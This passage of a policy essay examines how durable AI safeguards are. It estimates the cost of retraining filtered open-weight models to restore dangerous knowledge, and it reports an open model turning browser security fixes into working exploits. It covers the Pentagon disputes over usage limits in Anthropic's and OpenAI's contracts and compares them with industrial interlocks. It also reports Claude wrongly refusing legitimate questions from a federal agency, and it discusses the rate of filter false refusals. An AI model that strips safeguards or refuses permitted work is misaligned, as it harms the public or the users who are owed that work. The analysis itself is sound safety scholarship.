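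Developers may be able to make retraining more expensive. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered medical text out of a model's training data and periodically trained the model to get worse at such text. A model with a billion weights then needed more than 20 times as much retraining to match an unfiltered model as it would have needed after filtering alone. If the same multiple applied to the *Deep Ignorance* model, the computing would cost about $1,000 instead of $50, which would discourage some hobbyists but probably not a criminal group.

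### Data, skill and size

The $50 covers only the computing. An attacker also needs the right text to retrain on, and O'Brien and colleagues think finding that text may be the real obstacle. They retrained on fairly harmless documents from a project whose creators spent more than $200,000 on its data and tests. To teach a model how to make a weapon, an attacker would have to collect material that is harder to find, and would need the expertise to tell which of it was correct.

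The strength of this reply depends on the subject. It is weak for protein models, because most of the relevant sequences are in public databases, so Maiwald and colleagues left the cost of collecting them out of their estimate. When they removed only some families of viruses from the training data, the model mostly did not learn about those families from the others, which is encouraging for people who want to restrict access to the most dangerous sequences. The reply is stronger for practical laboratory knowledge, since much of it has never been written down in one place.

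But only one person has to assemble the data. The cost to each user is roughly

(data + computing + labour) ÷ number of people who share the result

If a group of volunteers spends $200,000 on data and $50 on computing and gives the model to 1,000 people, the cost is about $200 per person. People who strip safeguards from models as a hobby tend to publish them, but a terrorist would probably keep such a model secret and bear the whole cost.

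The other reply is that the price of undoing the filtering could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. Maiwald and colleagues think this is plausible because both the price and the loss from filtering grew with the size of the protein models. Between the two largest sizes in the table, the number of weights grew by a factor of about 4.6 and the price by a factor of three to six. If the price kept rising in proportion to size, restoring a model with 300 billion weights would cost around $5,000 to $8,000. Nobody has tested this, and the price might rise faster, but it would have to rise much faster to stop a government or a well-funded gang.

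Tse and colleagues argue that the largest open-weight models are a risk mainly in the hands of attackers with plenty of resources, because running and fine-tuning them takes so much computing power and expertise. The point is reasonable, although one of the two organisations behind their framework, the Chinese company Z.AI, releases such models itself. But any given ability may not stay limited to large models for long. The research organisation Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer match the best models of a year or less before.

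### How much time a limit on closed models buys

If nobody can make a limit last in an open-weight model, a limit on a closed model, whose weights the developer keeps, works only until an open-weight model has the same abilities. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The difference on its index of general ability was 8 points, about the same as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

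Other estimates of the lag differ. The Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), gives a range of 3 to 12 months, depending on the ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, puts the lag in hacking ability at 6 to 7 months as of October 2026. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the gap is almost twice as large on private tests as on public ones, perhaps because developers can prepare for tests they have seen. If so, the true average could be closer to eight months than four.

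Suppose a company releases a hosted model in January with a filter that nobody can beat, and an equally capable open-weight model appears in May. Somebody who already has the data may need a day or two to strip the open model's safeguards, so the limit lasts about four months. Better safeguards on the open model would add little time unless they were far harder to remove.

Some developers of open-weight models barely try to build in limits. British and American government testers examined Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, it did better at offensive hacking than an earlier leading open model but much worse than the leading American models, and it did not refuse to help with such work. The model's weaker abilities protected potential victims here, but that protection disappears as open models improve.

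The value of a few months' delay depends on what people can do with it. The AI Security Institute describes the gap in hacking ability as preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix flaws before attackers have anything comparable. Mozilla used early access to Mythos to do this. A hospital that installs updates every three months would have two chances to install fixes during a six-month gap.

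The extra time that a closed model gives defenders is useful only if repairs reach users quickly. In late October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. The developers had published the fixes, but users had not yet received them. Publishing a fix can thus reveal the flaw to attackers, and an open model that couldn't have found the flaw may still be able to exploit it.

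A short delay is less useful against biological weapons. Software companies can repair a browser within weeks, but nobody can make a population immune to an unknown pathogen in four months. Governments could still use the delay to take steps such as making DNA screening compulsory.

### What open release gives in return

A government could try to lengthen the delay by stopping companies from publishing the weights of their strongest models, but this would sacrifice some benefits of open models. Researchers need the weights to study how a model works inside, and outsiders can test an open model without the developer's permission. A clinic can run one on its own computers and keep patient records there. People can adapt one to a language that large companies neglect. Tse and colleagues add that open models spread power over AI beyond a few companies and countries.

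Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues the last point most strongly. Only 39 countries host public cloud computing regions, and only 30 of those have the chips AI needs. Other countries can run smaller open models locally or send their data abroad. He argues that restrictions would drive people towards suppliers that nobody oversees, and mentions chip smuggling and a survey in which 69 per cent of organisations suspected or knew that their staff used forbidden AI tools.

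His evidence shows people evade restrictions on things that already exist. It applies less to a model its developer never publishes, because nobody can pass such a model on without first stealing it. He is more convincing about models that are already public, where a ban in one country would mostly hamper that country's law-abiding users. He also observes that Qi and colleagues' cheap attack worked on a hosted model whose owner let customers fine-tune it, so keeping the weights private isn't enough. But a company that sells fine-tuning can inspect the training examples and stop offering the service, and it can do neither after releasing the weights.

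Open models help defenders as well as attackers. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face, a site where many people share open models, used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a nonprofit, calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week, faster than a hospital can adapt. Epoch's Firefox result supports Papadatos. Still, a hosted model's filter might block some of a defender's work.

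These benefits are a good reason to leave most open releases alone. If people can already download several models that write convincing phishing emails, another one adds almost no risk. The hard case is the first open model to offer some dangerous ability, such as real help with a pathogen. Its developer can keep it hosted for six months and watch how people try to misuse it before publishing the weights. Once the weights are out, the developer can't take them back. Waiting delays the benefits by six months, while publishing too early could do much greater, permanent harm. The case for waiting therefore seems strong only for that small group of models.

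A developer might also compromise by publishing a version without knowledge of the dangerous field and hosting the full version for vetted users. Maiwald and colleagues describe methods that concentrate such knowledge in one part of a model during training, which the developer can then remove before release. The clinic and the language community would lose very little. Whether the published version still lacked that knowledge later would again depend on how much it cost to retrain.

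Governments have paid less attention to open-weight models than to hosted ones. A voluntary White House scheme reviews certain closed models for cyberattack risk but doesn't yet cover open ones, The Next Web reports.

### A test for a limit that lasts

Developers' own claims are a poor guide to how much retraining a defence can withstand. *TamperBench* (2026) notes that researchers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of retraining steps, while outsiders who attack the best defences find that they last only several hundred. It applies a common set of nine attacks to 21 open-weight models, so people can at least compare defences on equal terms. Like FAR.AI's fixed set of jailbreaks, it gives only a minimum standard.

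A convincing test would need an otherwise identical model without the limit, as in the studies of filtering, so that testers would know what full recovery looks like. Several outside teams would then try to restore the missing ability in the limited model by any means, including giving it documents to read. Some teams would receive suitable training data and others would have to collect their own. Comparing their results would show how much of the obstacle is data and how much is computing, which nobody has measured properly.

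The teams should also have to restore a useful capability. Multiple-choice questions are a weak measure of this, since O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer was correct for 46 per cent of the questions in the original biology test. A harmless laboratory task like the one proposed for testing filters would be much better, if the testers could afford it. Running the test on models of several sizes would show whether the cost of recovery rises fast enough with size to matter for the model the developer wants to release.

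Tests of a limit should report how much money and time it takes to remove, so that these can be compared with the attacker's other options. If removing a limit takes $80,000 and three months, but another open model gives the same help for free, the limit prevents very little. It might prevent a lot if the only alternative is to hire a team of virologists.

Any estimate of the price should also cover later years, because copies of the model stay in circulation while computing gets cheaper. Gomes cites a Stanford report that the cost of AI hardware has been falling by about 30 per cent a year. At that rate, computing that costs $100,000 on the day of release would cost about $2,800 ten years later ($100,000 × 0.7¹⁰).

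## When the operator changes the deployment or the purpose

A large customer that wants a model without limits may be able to press the supplier to leave them out instead of paying someone to remove them. The American military told Anthropic to drop two prohibitions on military uses of Claude, and when Anthropic kept them, the government tried to cut the company off from every military contractor. Here the possible misuser is the operator itself. The Pentagon runs the system, decides what its staff may do with it, and can buy from another supplier.

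### Two prohibitions in a contract

Anthropic supplies national-security customers with versions of Claude called Claude Gov. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes how their limits differ from the commercial model's. The commercial model has safeguards that can intervene when they detect harmful use. On Claude Gov, a program gives each prompt a risk score but can't block anything, and Anthropic can't see the scores. The military's usage policy allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, which roughly means letting software decide whom to kill.

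These two bans existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't see what the military asked Claude, so they were written rules without logging, the easiest kind of control to defy. Anthropic also couldn't alter or shut down a model once the military had it. A deployed Claude model stays the same until somebody replaces it with a new one, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test first.

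In autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on a new internal platform, the Pentagon told Anthropic to lift every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made this general policy on 9 January 2026. His memo gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services, and told them to use models free of usage policies that might limit lawful military work. In *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026), Jessica Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law, interprets the second instruction as covering technical limits as well as contract terms. She adds that the agency that buys for civilian departments has drafted a similar clause. It would forbid AI systems to refuse work because of a supplier's own policies, which would make some built-in limits a breach of contract. By contrast, in 1998 Congress made it illegal to sell tools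 for breaking a built-in limit.

Anthropic agreed to give up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, an agency that buys phone-location records from a broker may not need a warrant, and a model could use those records to trace the daily movements of millions of people. If such a use is lawful, a contract that permits "any lawful use" does not prevent it.

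Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which would shut it out of military work, or use a wartime production law to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats contradict each other, since one implies that Claude is a danger to the military and the other that it is essential. Amodei publicly refused on the 26th. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the "supply chain risk" label and told military contractors to stop doing any business with the company.

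### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon that same day. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines", which prohibit using the technology for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons or for high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The contract still allows "all lawful purposes". OpenAI relies on built-in limits as well as contract terms to enforce the red lines. It runs the models on cloud servers instead of handing them over, and it keeps control of its safety software, including filters that it can update. Engineers and safety researchers with security clearances also follow the work.

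OpenAI argues that this protects its red lines better than a usage policy alone, and the argument has some merit. Anthropic could not have detected or stopped a breach of its bans. OpenAI can at least add a filter, and it might notice a breach if it can read the logs.

The contract's wording is weaker than the red lines, though. It forbids using the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons" only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so the Pentagon could not loosen the ban later by rewriting its own policy. Tillipman objects that outsiders can't judge how well this works without the full contract, which OpenAI has not published.

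After a public backlash, the two sides added a clause on 2 March barring anyone from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. Tillipman worries about the word "intentionally". If an analyst asked for everyone who has been in contact with a foreign suspect, and the answer included detailed profiles of 200 Americans, the analyst could say he intended to investigate only the foreigner. A ban that covered foreseeable results, or a rule on handling such profiles, would deal with this case, but the published wording contains neither.

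### What cloud hosting rules out

OpenAI says its models can't power fully autonomous weapons because the contract covers only cloud deployment, and such weapons would require "edge deployment", in which the model runs on a device in the field, such as a computer inside a drone.

The claim is right about a weapon that has to guide itself in flight, because a connection to a data centre is too slow and unreliable for steering it in its last moments. A drone moving at 50 metres per second covers 100 metres while it waits two seconds for a reply, and it gets no reply if the enemy jams the connection.

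Choosing a target is different, because it can happen hours before a strike. Suppose a model in a data centre ranks 300 sites by military importance, and another program sends the coordinates of the top 50 to missiles that can fly to a fixed point without further help. If nobody reviews the list, software has chosen what to destroy. Keeping OpenAI's model in the cloud doesn't prevent this, though the contract may forbid it.

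OpenAI's filters would have to catch it instead, and they have the same difficulty as a filter for phishing emails. A request to rank 300 sites looks the same whether a general will study the answer or a program will act on it. OpenAI's cleared staff could ask how the answer will be used, but OpenAI has not said whether they see every use or can stop one. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that they "do not get to make operational decisions".

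Even when a person is in charge, their control depends on how much time they have for each decision. If one officer has to approve all 300 targets in an eight-hour shift, he has 96 seconds for each, whether or not the software runs in the cloud. He could reject an obvious hospital in that time, but he could hardly check whether the intelligence about a warehouse was out of date.

Something like this may already have happened with Claude. The military uses Claude on classified networks through Maven Smart System, a program from the software company Palantir. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that Claude was generating proposed targets in the American campaign against Iran. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), citing CNBC, reports that the Pentagon used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed. Fox News' *US military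 confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that the military confirmed using AI and said people make the final decisions, but the confirmation didn't name Claude. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* relays an Al Jazeera report that the military had also used Claude in the January operation that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro.

Claude therefore seems likely to have had some part in the war, but the claim about targets depends on the Post. If the Post is right, the work probably broke neither of Anthropic's bans, because a person still chose whether to attack. The ban on lethal autonomous warfare, like OpenAI's cloud hosting, still allows a model to do most of the target selection.

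### When the contract and the software disagree

Tillipman explains that if the Pentagon used a model for something its contract forbade, the supplier could do little about it in time. Under ordinary federal contracts, a company that disagrees with the government usually has to keep working and claim money later. Many AI deals seem to use a more flexible kind of agreement that the usual disputes law doesn't cover, so the company has only the remedies it negotiated. Either way, a decision could come months or years after the forbidden use.

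The supplier might be able to end the contract, but by then the forbidden act has already happened, and ending the contract withdraws the technology from every user, including those who obeyed the rules. Tillipman also cites the Post's report that if Anthropic had told the military to stop using Claude, the government would have used its powers to keep the model until it had a replacement.

A built-in limit can stop misuse before it happens. If OpenAI's software blocks a request to track an American citizen, the tracking doesn't happen, at least not with that model. Tillipman thinks this may be the most meaningful protection in the agreement. But the contract allows all lawful uses and also leaves OpenAI in control of the safety software, so she asks which provision prevails if the software blocks something lawful. The published terms don't settle this. Hegseth's memo suggests that the Pentagon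 would expect the lawful use to go ahead, and Altman said he hoped good models would keep the government willing to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them".

Tillipman thinks the government accepted OpenAI's terms partly because they removed the risk that a supplier would disable the system during an operation. This is odd, because OpenAI has more technical power to interfere than Anthropic does. OpenAI keeps the model on servers it can reach and can change its filters at any time, whereas Anthropic can't access or change Claude once the military has it. The terms probably reassured the Pentagon because OpenAI let the government interpret the law.

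Companies between the developer and the user make this harder to follow. When Palantir builds Claude into Maven, Anthropic has a contract with Palantir, and Palantir has another with the Pentagon. The two contracts may give different rights, so Anthropic's terms may not determine how soldiers use the model. An integrator can also turn a tool for analysts into part of a weapon by connecting the model's ranked list of sites to the software that assigns missiles, even though the model's training and answers stay the same. The developer tested the model but may never have tested that combination.

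### One set of facts, two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had designated it under two laws. It won in California on 27 August 2026 and lost in Washington on 25 September.

| | California | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| What the law covers | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Is hostile intent necessary? | Yes | No |
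| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Skipped procedures | Unlawful | Harmless |
| Result | Designation struck down | Designation stands |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic didn't meet the law's definition of a risk, because the law targeted covert sabotage and Anthropic had openly insisted on contract terms. The government had first claimed that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation. When Anthropic showed that it lacked the access to do this, the government argued instead that the company might "poison" a future version. Lin noted that many software suppliers could do the same with an update.

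The government's behaviour weakened its case. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California points out that Emil Michael, the under secretary who wrote the risk memo, emailed Amodei two days later to say the two sides were "very close" to a deal. But Judge Lin did not decide whether Anthropic's limits were wise, and she left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, had already shown some sympathy for the government in April, when it declined to suspend the designation while the case went on. According to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, the judges didn't want to make the military keep "an unwanted vendor" of critical AI services during a war.

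Its September ruling, by two votes to one, matters more for built-in limits. The majority thought Claude's training could itself constrain military operations, even if Anthropic had no access to the model after delivery, according to a summary on Mondaq, a legal analysis site. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* quotes the majority's definition of "manipulate" as "arrange, operate, or control", which makes the supplier's motive irrelevant. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought the law did require malicious intent, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

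On the majority's reading, almost any limit that a supplier trains into a model could make it a supply chain risk. OpenAI's safety software would seem to qualify more easily than Claude, since OpenAI can change it at any time. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) asks whether a logistics company would count as a risk if it refused to send staff into a war zone without enough protection. The ruling doesn't require the government to exclude such suppliers, but it gives officials a strong threat to use in negotiations.

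On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Such requests usually fail, but Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*) thinks this one will probably succeed, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The exclusion's practical effect is also unsettled. In October, Steptoe reported that the Pentagon had still not posted the formal order it needs to apply the exclusion broadly.

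### When a limit fails a soldier

The Pentagon's fear that a wrongful refusal by Claude could cause deaths is reasonable, even if it treated Anthropic unreasonably. A medical officer who asks how to treat soldiers exposed to a nerve agent could meet the same refusal as the emergency doctor, with many more patients waiting. Steptoe reports that the D.C. Circuit also found this fear reasonable, partly because Claude had refused to answer researchers at another agency.

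Wrongful refusals would also be common enough to matter. Anthropic's newest filters for its commercial models block about 0.05 per cent of traffic. At that rate, a headquarters sending 20,000 requests a day would have about ten blocked. The real number would probably be higher, since soldiers ask about explosives and poisons more often than most people.

Exceptions are a problem too. Michael says that Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for permission to cross one of its red lines. No commander would want to depend on a company executive being available to answer. Supporters of the government also argue that voters can't remove a supplier's board as they can a president, an objection that applies to private limits in general. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) objects to a company that embeds itself in military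 systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

These arguments are much stronger against refusals and filters than against Anthropic's two bans. If a ban exists only in a contract, the software will still answer a soldier in action. The refusals at the other agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, came from the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked to fix them when it heard about them. The military can also test each version of Claude Gov with realistic questions before relying on it.

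Michael also described the limits as broader than the record shows. According to Freedom Bunker, he said on CNBC in November that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. But by the end of the negotiations, Anthropic had agreed to drop everything except the bans on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare. The ban on lethal autonomous warfare was partly meant to protect soldiers. If Amodei is right that Claude isn't reliable enough to choose whom to kill, a model that obeys every order could attack the wrong people, including the army's own troops.

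### A drone maker and a drug company

A company that builds limits into its product can later remove them without any dispute. For years DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the market for small drones, used software to stop its drones from flying near places such as airports and power stations unless the pilot got permission to unlock the area. In January 2025 it replaced these blocks in the United States with warnings that a pilot can dismiss. DJI said this matched the American aviation regulator's approach, under which the pilot is responsible for flying legally. It had already made a similar change in Europe.

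One argument for removing the blocks was that they sometimes stopped people who were allowed to fly, such as inspectors working at a power station. Another was that most drones in America now have to broadcast their identity and position, which makes an illegal flight easier to trace. But tracing helps only after the drone has entered the airport's airspace. DJI in effect replaced a built-in limit with a rule and a log. No American law required the blocks, so DJI could remove them without anyone's permission.

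An operator can also keep the software and change its purpose. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues described such a case in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*. They worked at a small American company whose model designed possible medicines and avoided toxic ones. For a conference on the security risks of new technology, they made it favor toxic molecules instead. In less than six hours, the model generated 40,000 molecules that it predicted would be highly toxic, including VX, one of the deadliest nerve agents, and some that it predicted would be more toxic than VX.

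The researchers made none of these molecules, so the predictions about the new ones are untested, and anyone who wanted to use the molecules would still have to make them. But the researchers didn't need to defeat a safeguard. The model avoided poisons only as long as its owners wanted medicines. A filter would have given little more protection, since the same owners could have switched it off.

### Who can change it, who is told and who can refuse

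A limit on an operator has to depend on somebody other than the operator. The limits in these cases did so to different degrees.

| Limit | Who can change or defy it | Who would find out | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's contract bans | The military, by ignoring them | Only people inside the operation | Anthropic, before it signs or supplies a new model |
| OpenAI's safety software | OpenAI | OpenAI and perhaps the Pentagon | OpenAI, request by request |
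| DJI's flight blocks | DJI | The public, because DJI announced it | Nobody outside DJI |
| The drug model's goal | Its owners | Nobody outside, unless they publish | The owners' own staff |

The simplest improvement is to require two parties to agree before anyone lifts a limit, though this makes exceptions slower. If each party is out of reach 2 per cent of the time, independently, a request for an exception will fail about 4 per cent of the time (1 − 0.98²). That would be acceptable for surveillance of Americans, where an agency can usually wait a day for a judge, but it would work poorly for an officer under fire. A better model for him is the German rule that lets a driver override an automated car and explain himself afterwards. The software could let the officer lift the limit at once but keep a record that he can't delete.

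Somebody outside his chain of command then has to read the record. Suppliers are badly placed to do this. An Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in one operation during a conversation with another software company. The Pentagon later cited the question as a reason not to trust Anthropic, although Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company had no objection. A congressional committee would be harder to punish, but notifying it isn't enough if the notice leaves out the reasons for the decision. The law that Hegseth used in the California case required him to explain to Congress which milder measures he had considered. Lin found that he sent six identical letters to committees without this explanation, and the designation took effect anyway.

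The ability to refuse is the hardest part to preserve. Lessig's missile crews could refuse to launch because no one could launch the missiles without them. As software carries out more of an operation, fewer people have to take part, so fewer can refuse. OpenAI's cleared engineers might partly make up for this if their contract let them halt a task and protected them for doing so.

A company's refusal has limited effect when it has competitors. Altman told his staff he expected at least one competitor, which he assumed would be xAI, to tell the Pentagon "We'll do whatever you want". Michael says the military no longer uses Claude for the work Anthropic refused to allow, but the Pentagon can still look for another supplier. To keep AI out of mass surveillance whoever supplies the model, Congress would have to forbid the surveillance itself, because a supplier's terms bind only customers who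 accept them.

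## What safety engineering shows about interlocks and procedures

Factory owners have long been in a position similar to the Pentagon's. They run the machine, lose money when a guard slows it down, and can remove the guard. Safety engineers have studied such choices for decades and can count the resulting injuries, whereas most evidence about AI safeguards comes from tests.

### Why instructions rank near the bottom

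The *Hierarchy of Controls*, from America's National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), ranks ways of protecting workers in five levels. The table applies these levels to ink fumes in a print shop and, as a rough parallel, to fraud through a company's payment agent.

| Level | Ink fumes | Fraud through a payment agent |
|---|---|---|
| Eliminate the hazard | Stop printing on site | Give the agent no connection to the bank |
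| Substitute something safer | Use plant-based ink | Let the agent draft payments for somebody else to send |
| Engineering control | Ventilation | A cap in the payment system |
| Administrative control | Training and shorter shifts at the press | A policy on invoices |
| Personal protective equipment | Respirators | Managers who check their own bank statements |

The first three levels work without much human action, while the last two need constant effort from workers and supervisors. Ventilation protects a printer who is tired or rushed, but a respirator protects him only if he wears it properly every time. NIOSH adds that protective equipment may seem cheap but can cost more over time, especially when many people need it every day. The order is a rule of thumb for effectiveness, and a badly chosen substitute can bring new risks.

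Some downstream defences work more like ventilation than like the respirators in the bottom row. A DNA company's check on its orders, for example, protects people who have never heard of it. A warning to watch out for phishing emails is closer to a respirator, because it helps only the people who remember it.

The chemical engineer Trevor Kletz, in *Inherently Safer Plants*, wanted designers to start at the top of such a list. Engineers usually identified a plant's hazards and then added equipment to control them. Kletz preferred to avoid the hazards by using less of a dangerous material, replacing it with a safer one, using it in a less dangerous form, or removing a dangerous operation. The idea is very old. *Apply Inherently Safer Design Concepts to Existing Facilities* gives the example of villagers who built on high ground instead of managing floods with dikes.

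Two disasters showed why plants should hold less hazardous material, a principle Kletz summed up as "what you don't have, can't leak". In 1974 a leak at a chemical plant in Flixborough, England, caused one of the worst vapour cloud explosions on record. Plants of that type held large amounts of hot, flammable liquid because each pass converted only a little of it and the rest was recycled. Ten years later a toxic chemical leaked from a plant at Bhopal in India. Storing it there was convenient but not necessary, and afterwards many companies drastically cut their own stocks.

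He distinguishes three kinds of protection against fire. A water spray is active, because someone or something has to turn it on. Insulation is passive, because it works without being turned on, but it can fall off, or a maintenance crew can remove it and forget to put it back. A material that does not burn is inherently safe. In AI, a filter resembles the spray, and a trained refusal resembles the insulation. A model that never learned a dangerous subject comes closest to the material that does not burn.

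Kletz also explains why such designs spread slowly. A rotating device called Higee could halve the cost of distillation equipment and reduce the liquid it held. But distillation equipment was a small part of a project's total cost, and managers would not risk delaying a whole plant for a small saving. AI developers may hesitate for a similar reason, since they have to filter the training data before they know how dangerous an unfiltered model would have been.

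### A radiation machine that relied on its software

The Therac-25 was a cancer treatment machine made by AECL, a Canadian state-owned company. It could treat shallow tumours with a beam of electrons, or convert a much stronger beam into X-rays for deeper ones. If the strong beam reached a patient without passing through the equipment that converts or spreads it, the dose could be about a hundred times too high.

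The earlier Therac-20 had mechanical interlocks, which stop a machine from running in an unsafe state, and separate circuits that monitored the beam. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reports that AECL chose not to duplicate all of these in the Therac-25 and relied more on software. AECL's safety analysis left out programming errors and put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, without justifying the number.

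AECL installed 11 of the machines. Between June 1985 and January 1987 they gave six patients massive overdoses, and three of them died as a result.

In March 1986 an experienced operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays by mistake and changed it to "e" for electrons. She finished within about eight seconds, while the machine was still setting its magnets, and part of the software missed the change. Her patient should have received 180 rads (units of absorbed radiation). Later simulations suggest that he received between 16,500 and 25,000, in less than a second, on a spot about a centimetre wide. The screen showed an underdose and the message "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain. The machine often paused for harmless reasons, so she pressed the key to proceed, as operators normally did. Three weeks later the same sequence occurred with a second patient, who died.

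The Therac-20's software contained the same error that killed two people on the Therac-25. At a training centre in Chicago, new students edited their entries in unusual ways, which blew fuses and tripped breakers as often as three times a week. Nobody was hurt, because the Therac-20's protective circuits kept the beam off. The two machines differed in other ways too, but this is about as close to a controlled comparison as accidents provide.

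AECL was slow to restore the hardware interlocks it had left out. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in 1985, a consultant and the Canadian regulator both asked for an independent check on the turntable that moves equipment into the beam. AECL improved a switch instead and claimed that the machine was now at least 100,000 times safer, although it had been unable to reproduce the fault. When a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed a strange striped burn, the hospital ruled out an overdose partly because of this claim. After the Texas accidents, AECL told hospitals to take the cap off one key and tape over the switch beneath it.

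A different error injured a second Yakima patient in January 1987. The software skipped its check of the turntable whenever a certain counter was at zero. The counter could not go above 255, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass, and the operator happened to press a button at that moment. AECL finally added a separate sensor for the turntable and a circuit that stops the beam after one excessive pulse.

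Leveson and Turner blame a combination of causes, including overconfidence and poor reporting, and do not conclude that hardware is safe and software dangerous. They argue that fixing errors one at a time could not have made the machine safe because "there will always be another bug". They call safety a quality of the whole system in which software is used, much as Narayanan and Kapoor later argued about AI models. A company that replaced the bank's payment cap with a model's judgement of which payments look suspicious would repeat AECL's mistake. Replacements of this kind are common elsewhere. Three decades later, Leveson observed in *The Therac-25* that where hardware backups survive, software often controls them.

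### Why workers disable guards

The patients in Texas did not know that an interlock was missing, but in factories the people who disable a guard are often the ones it protects.

Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues (2006) studied the bypassing of protective devices on machines for Germany's accident insurers in *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen*. They asked 940 people, most of them inspectors and safety specialists, how common it was in metalworking firms. On average, respondents thought that just under 37 per cent of guards and other protective devices were out of action, permanently or some of the time. Companies' own safety specialists put the share at just under a third. These are informed guesses, since inspecting all of the roughly 133,000 firms would have been impractical.

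The researchers also examined 202 machines with a disabled safety device. Disabling the device took 12 minutes on average and usually required no special tool. About a quarter of the operators said it made the work faster, and others wanted to see what the machine was doing. When workers had disabled a device for normal running or for setting up, 30 to 40 per cent of the machines offered no safe way to do the job with the device working. When workers disabled a device for a particular task, they left it disabled during normal running in more than two-thirds of cases. In 19 cases, the manufacturer's maintenance or installation staff had shown customers how to disable the device.

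Nearly 60 per cent of the firms knowingly tolerated the practice, and 14 per cent of operators said that their employer expected it. On a scale from 1 to 6, inspectors rated the resulting danger at 4.2 and operators at 2.5. Apfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to experience, because someone who has reached past a missing guard many times without injury comes to believe that nothing will ever happen.

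DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* reports a follow-up survey of 839 people, conducted between 2020 and 2022, which put the share of machines with a disabled safeguard at 27.2 per cent. This does not show an improvement, because the first survey counted safeguards and the second counted machines. The second survey also covered many industries, and its figure for wood and metal firms was 39.6 per cent. Still, 57 per cent of respondents thought the practice had become less common over the previous ten years. According to EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022), disabled safeguards are thought to cause about 10,000 injuries a year in Germany.

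NIOSH says that the best engineering controls stop users from interfering with them and do not make the work harder. Many guards on German machines could be disabled and made the work harder. About 45 per cent of DGUV's respondents said that workers often or always disabled movable guards, but only 15 per cent said the same of devices such as light barriers. These stop a machine when a hand breaks a beam, and they get in the way less. KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012) therefore recommends designing machines around users' needs, so that users have less reason to disable safety devices. Some operators had asked for an extra setting that would let them watch the process safely.

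In firms where managers at least sometimes tolerated disabling safeguards, respondents estimated that 33 per cent of machines had a disabled safeguard, compared with 22.9 per cent elsewhere. The same people answered both questions, so someone who disliked their managers may have exaggerated both answers. Still, the difference is a reason not to treat the low rank of instructions as proof that rules fail. Many of these firms had a rule that nobody enforced, and more than half of the operators did not know the consequences of breaking it. The survey provides little evidence of how well an enforced rule would have worked.

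### Drivers, nurses and missile crews

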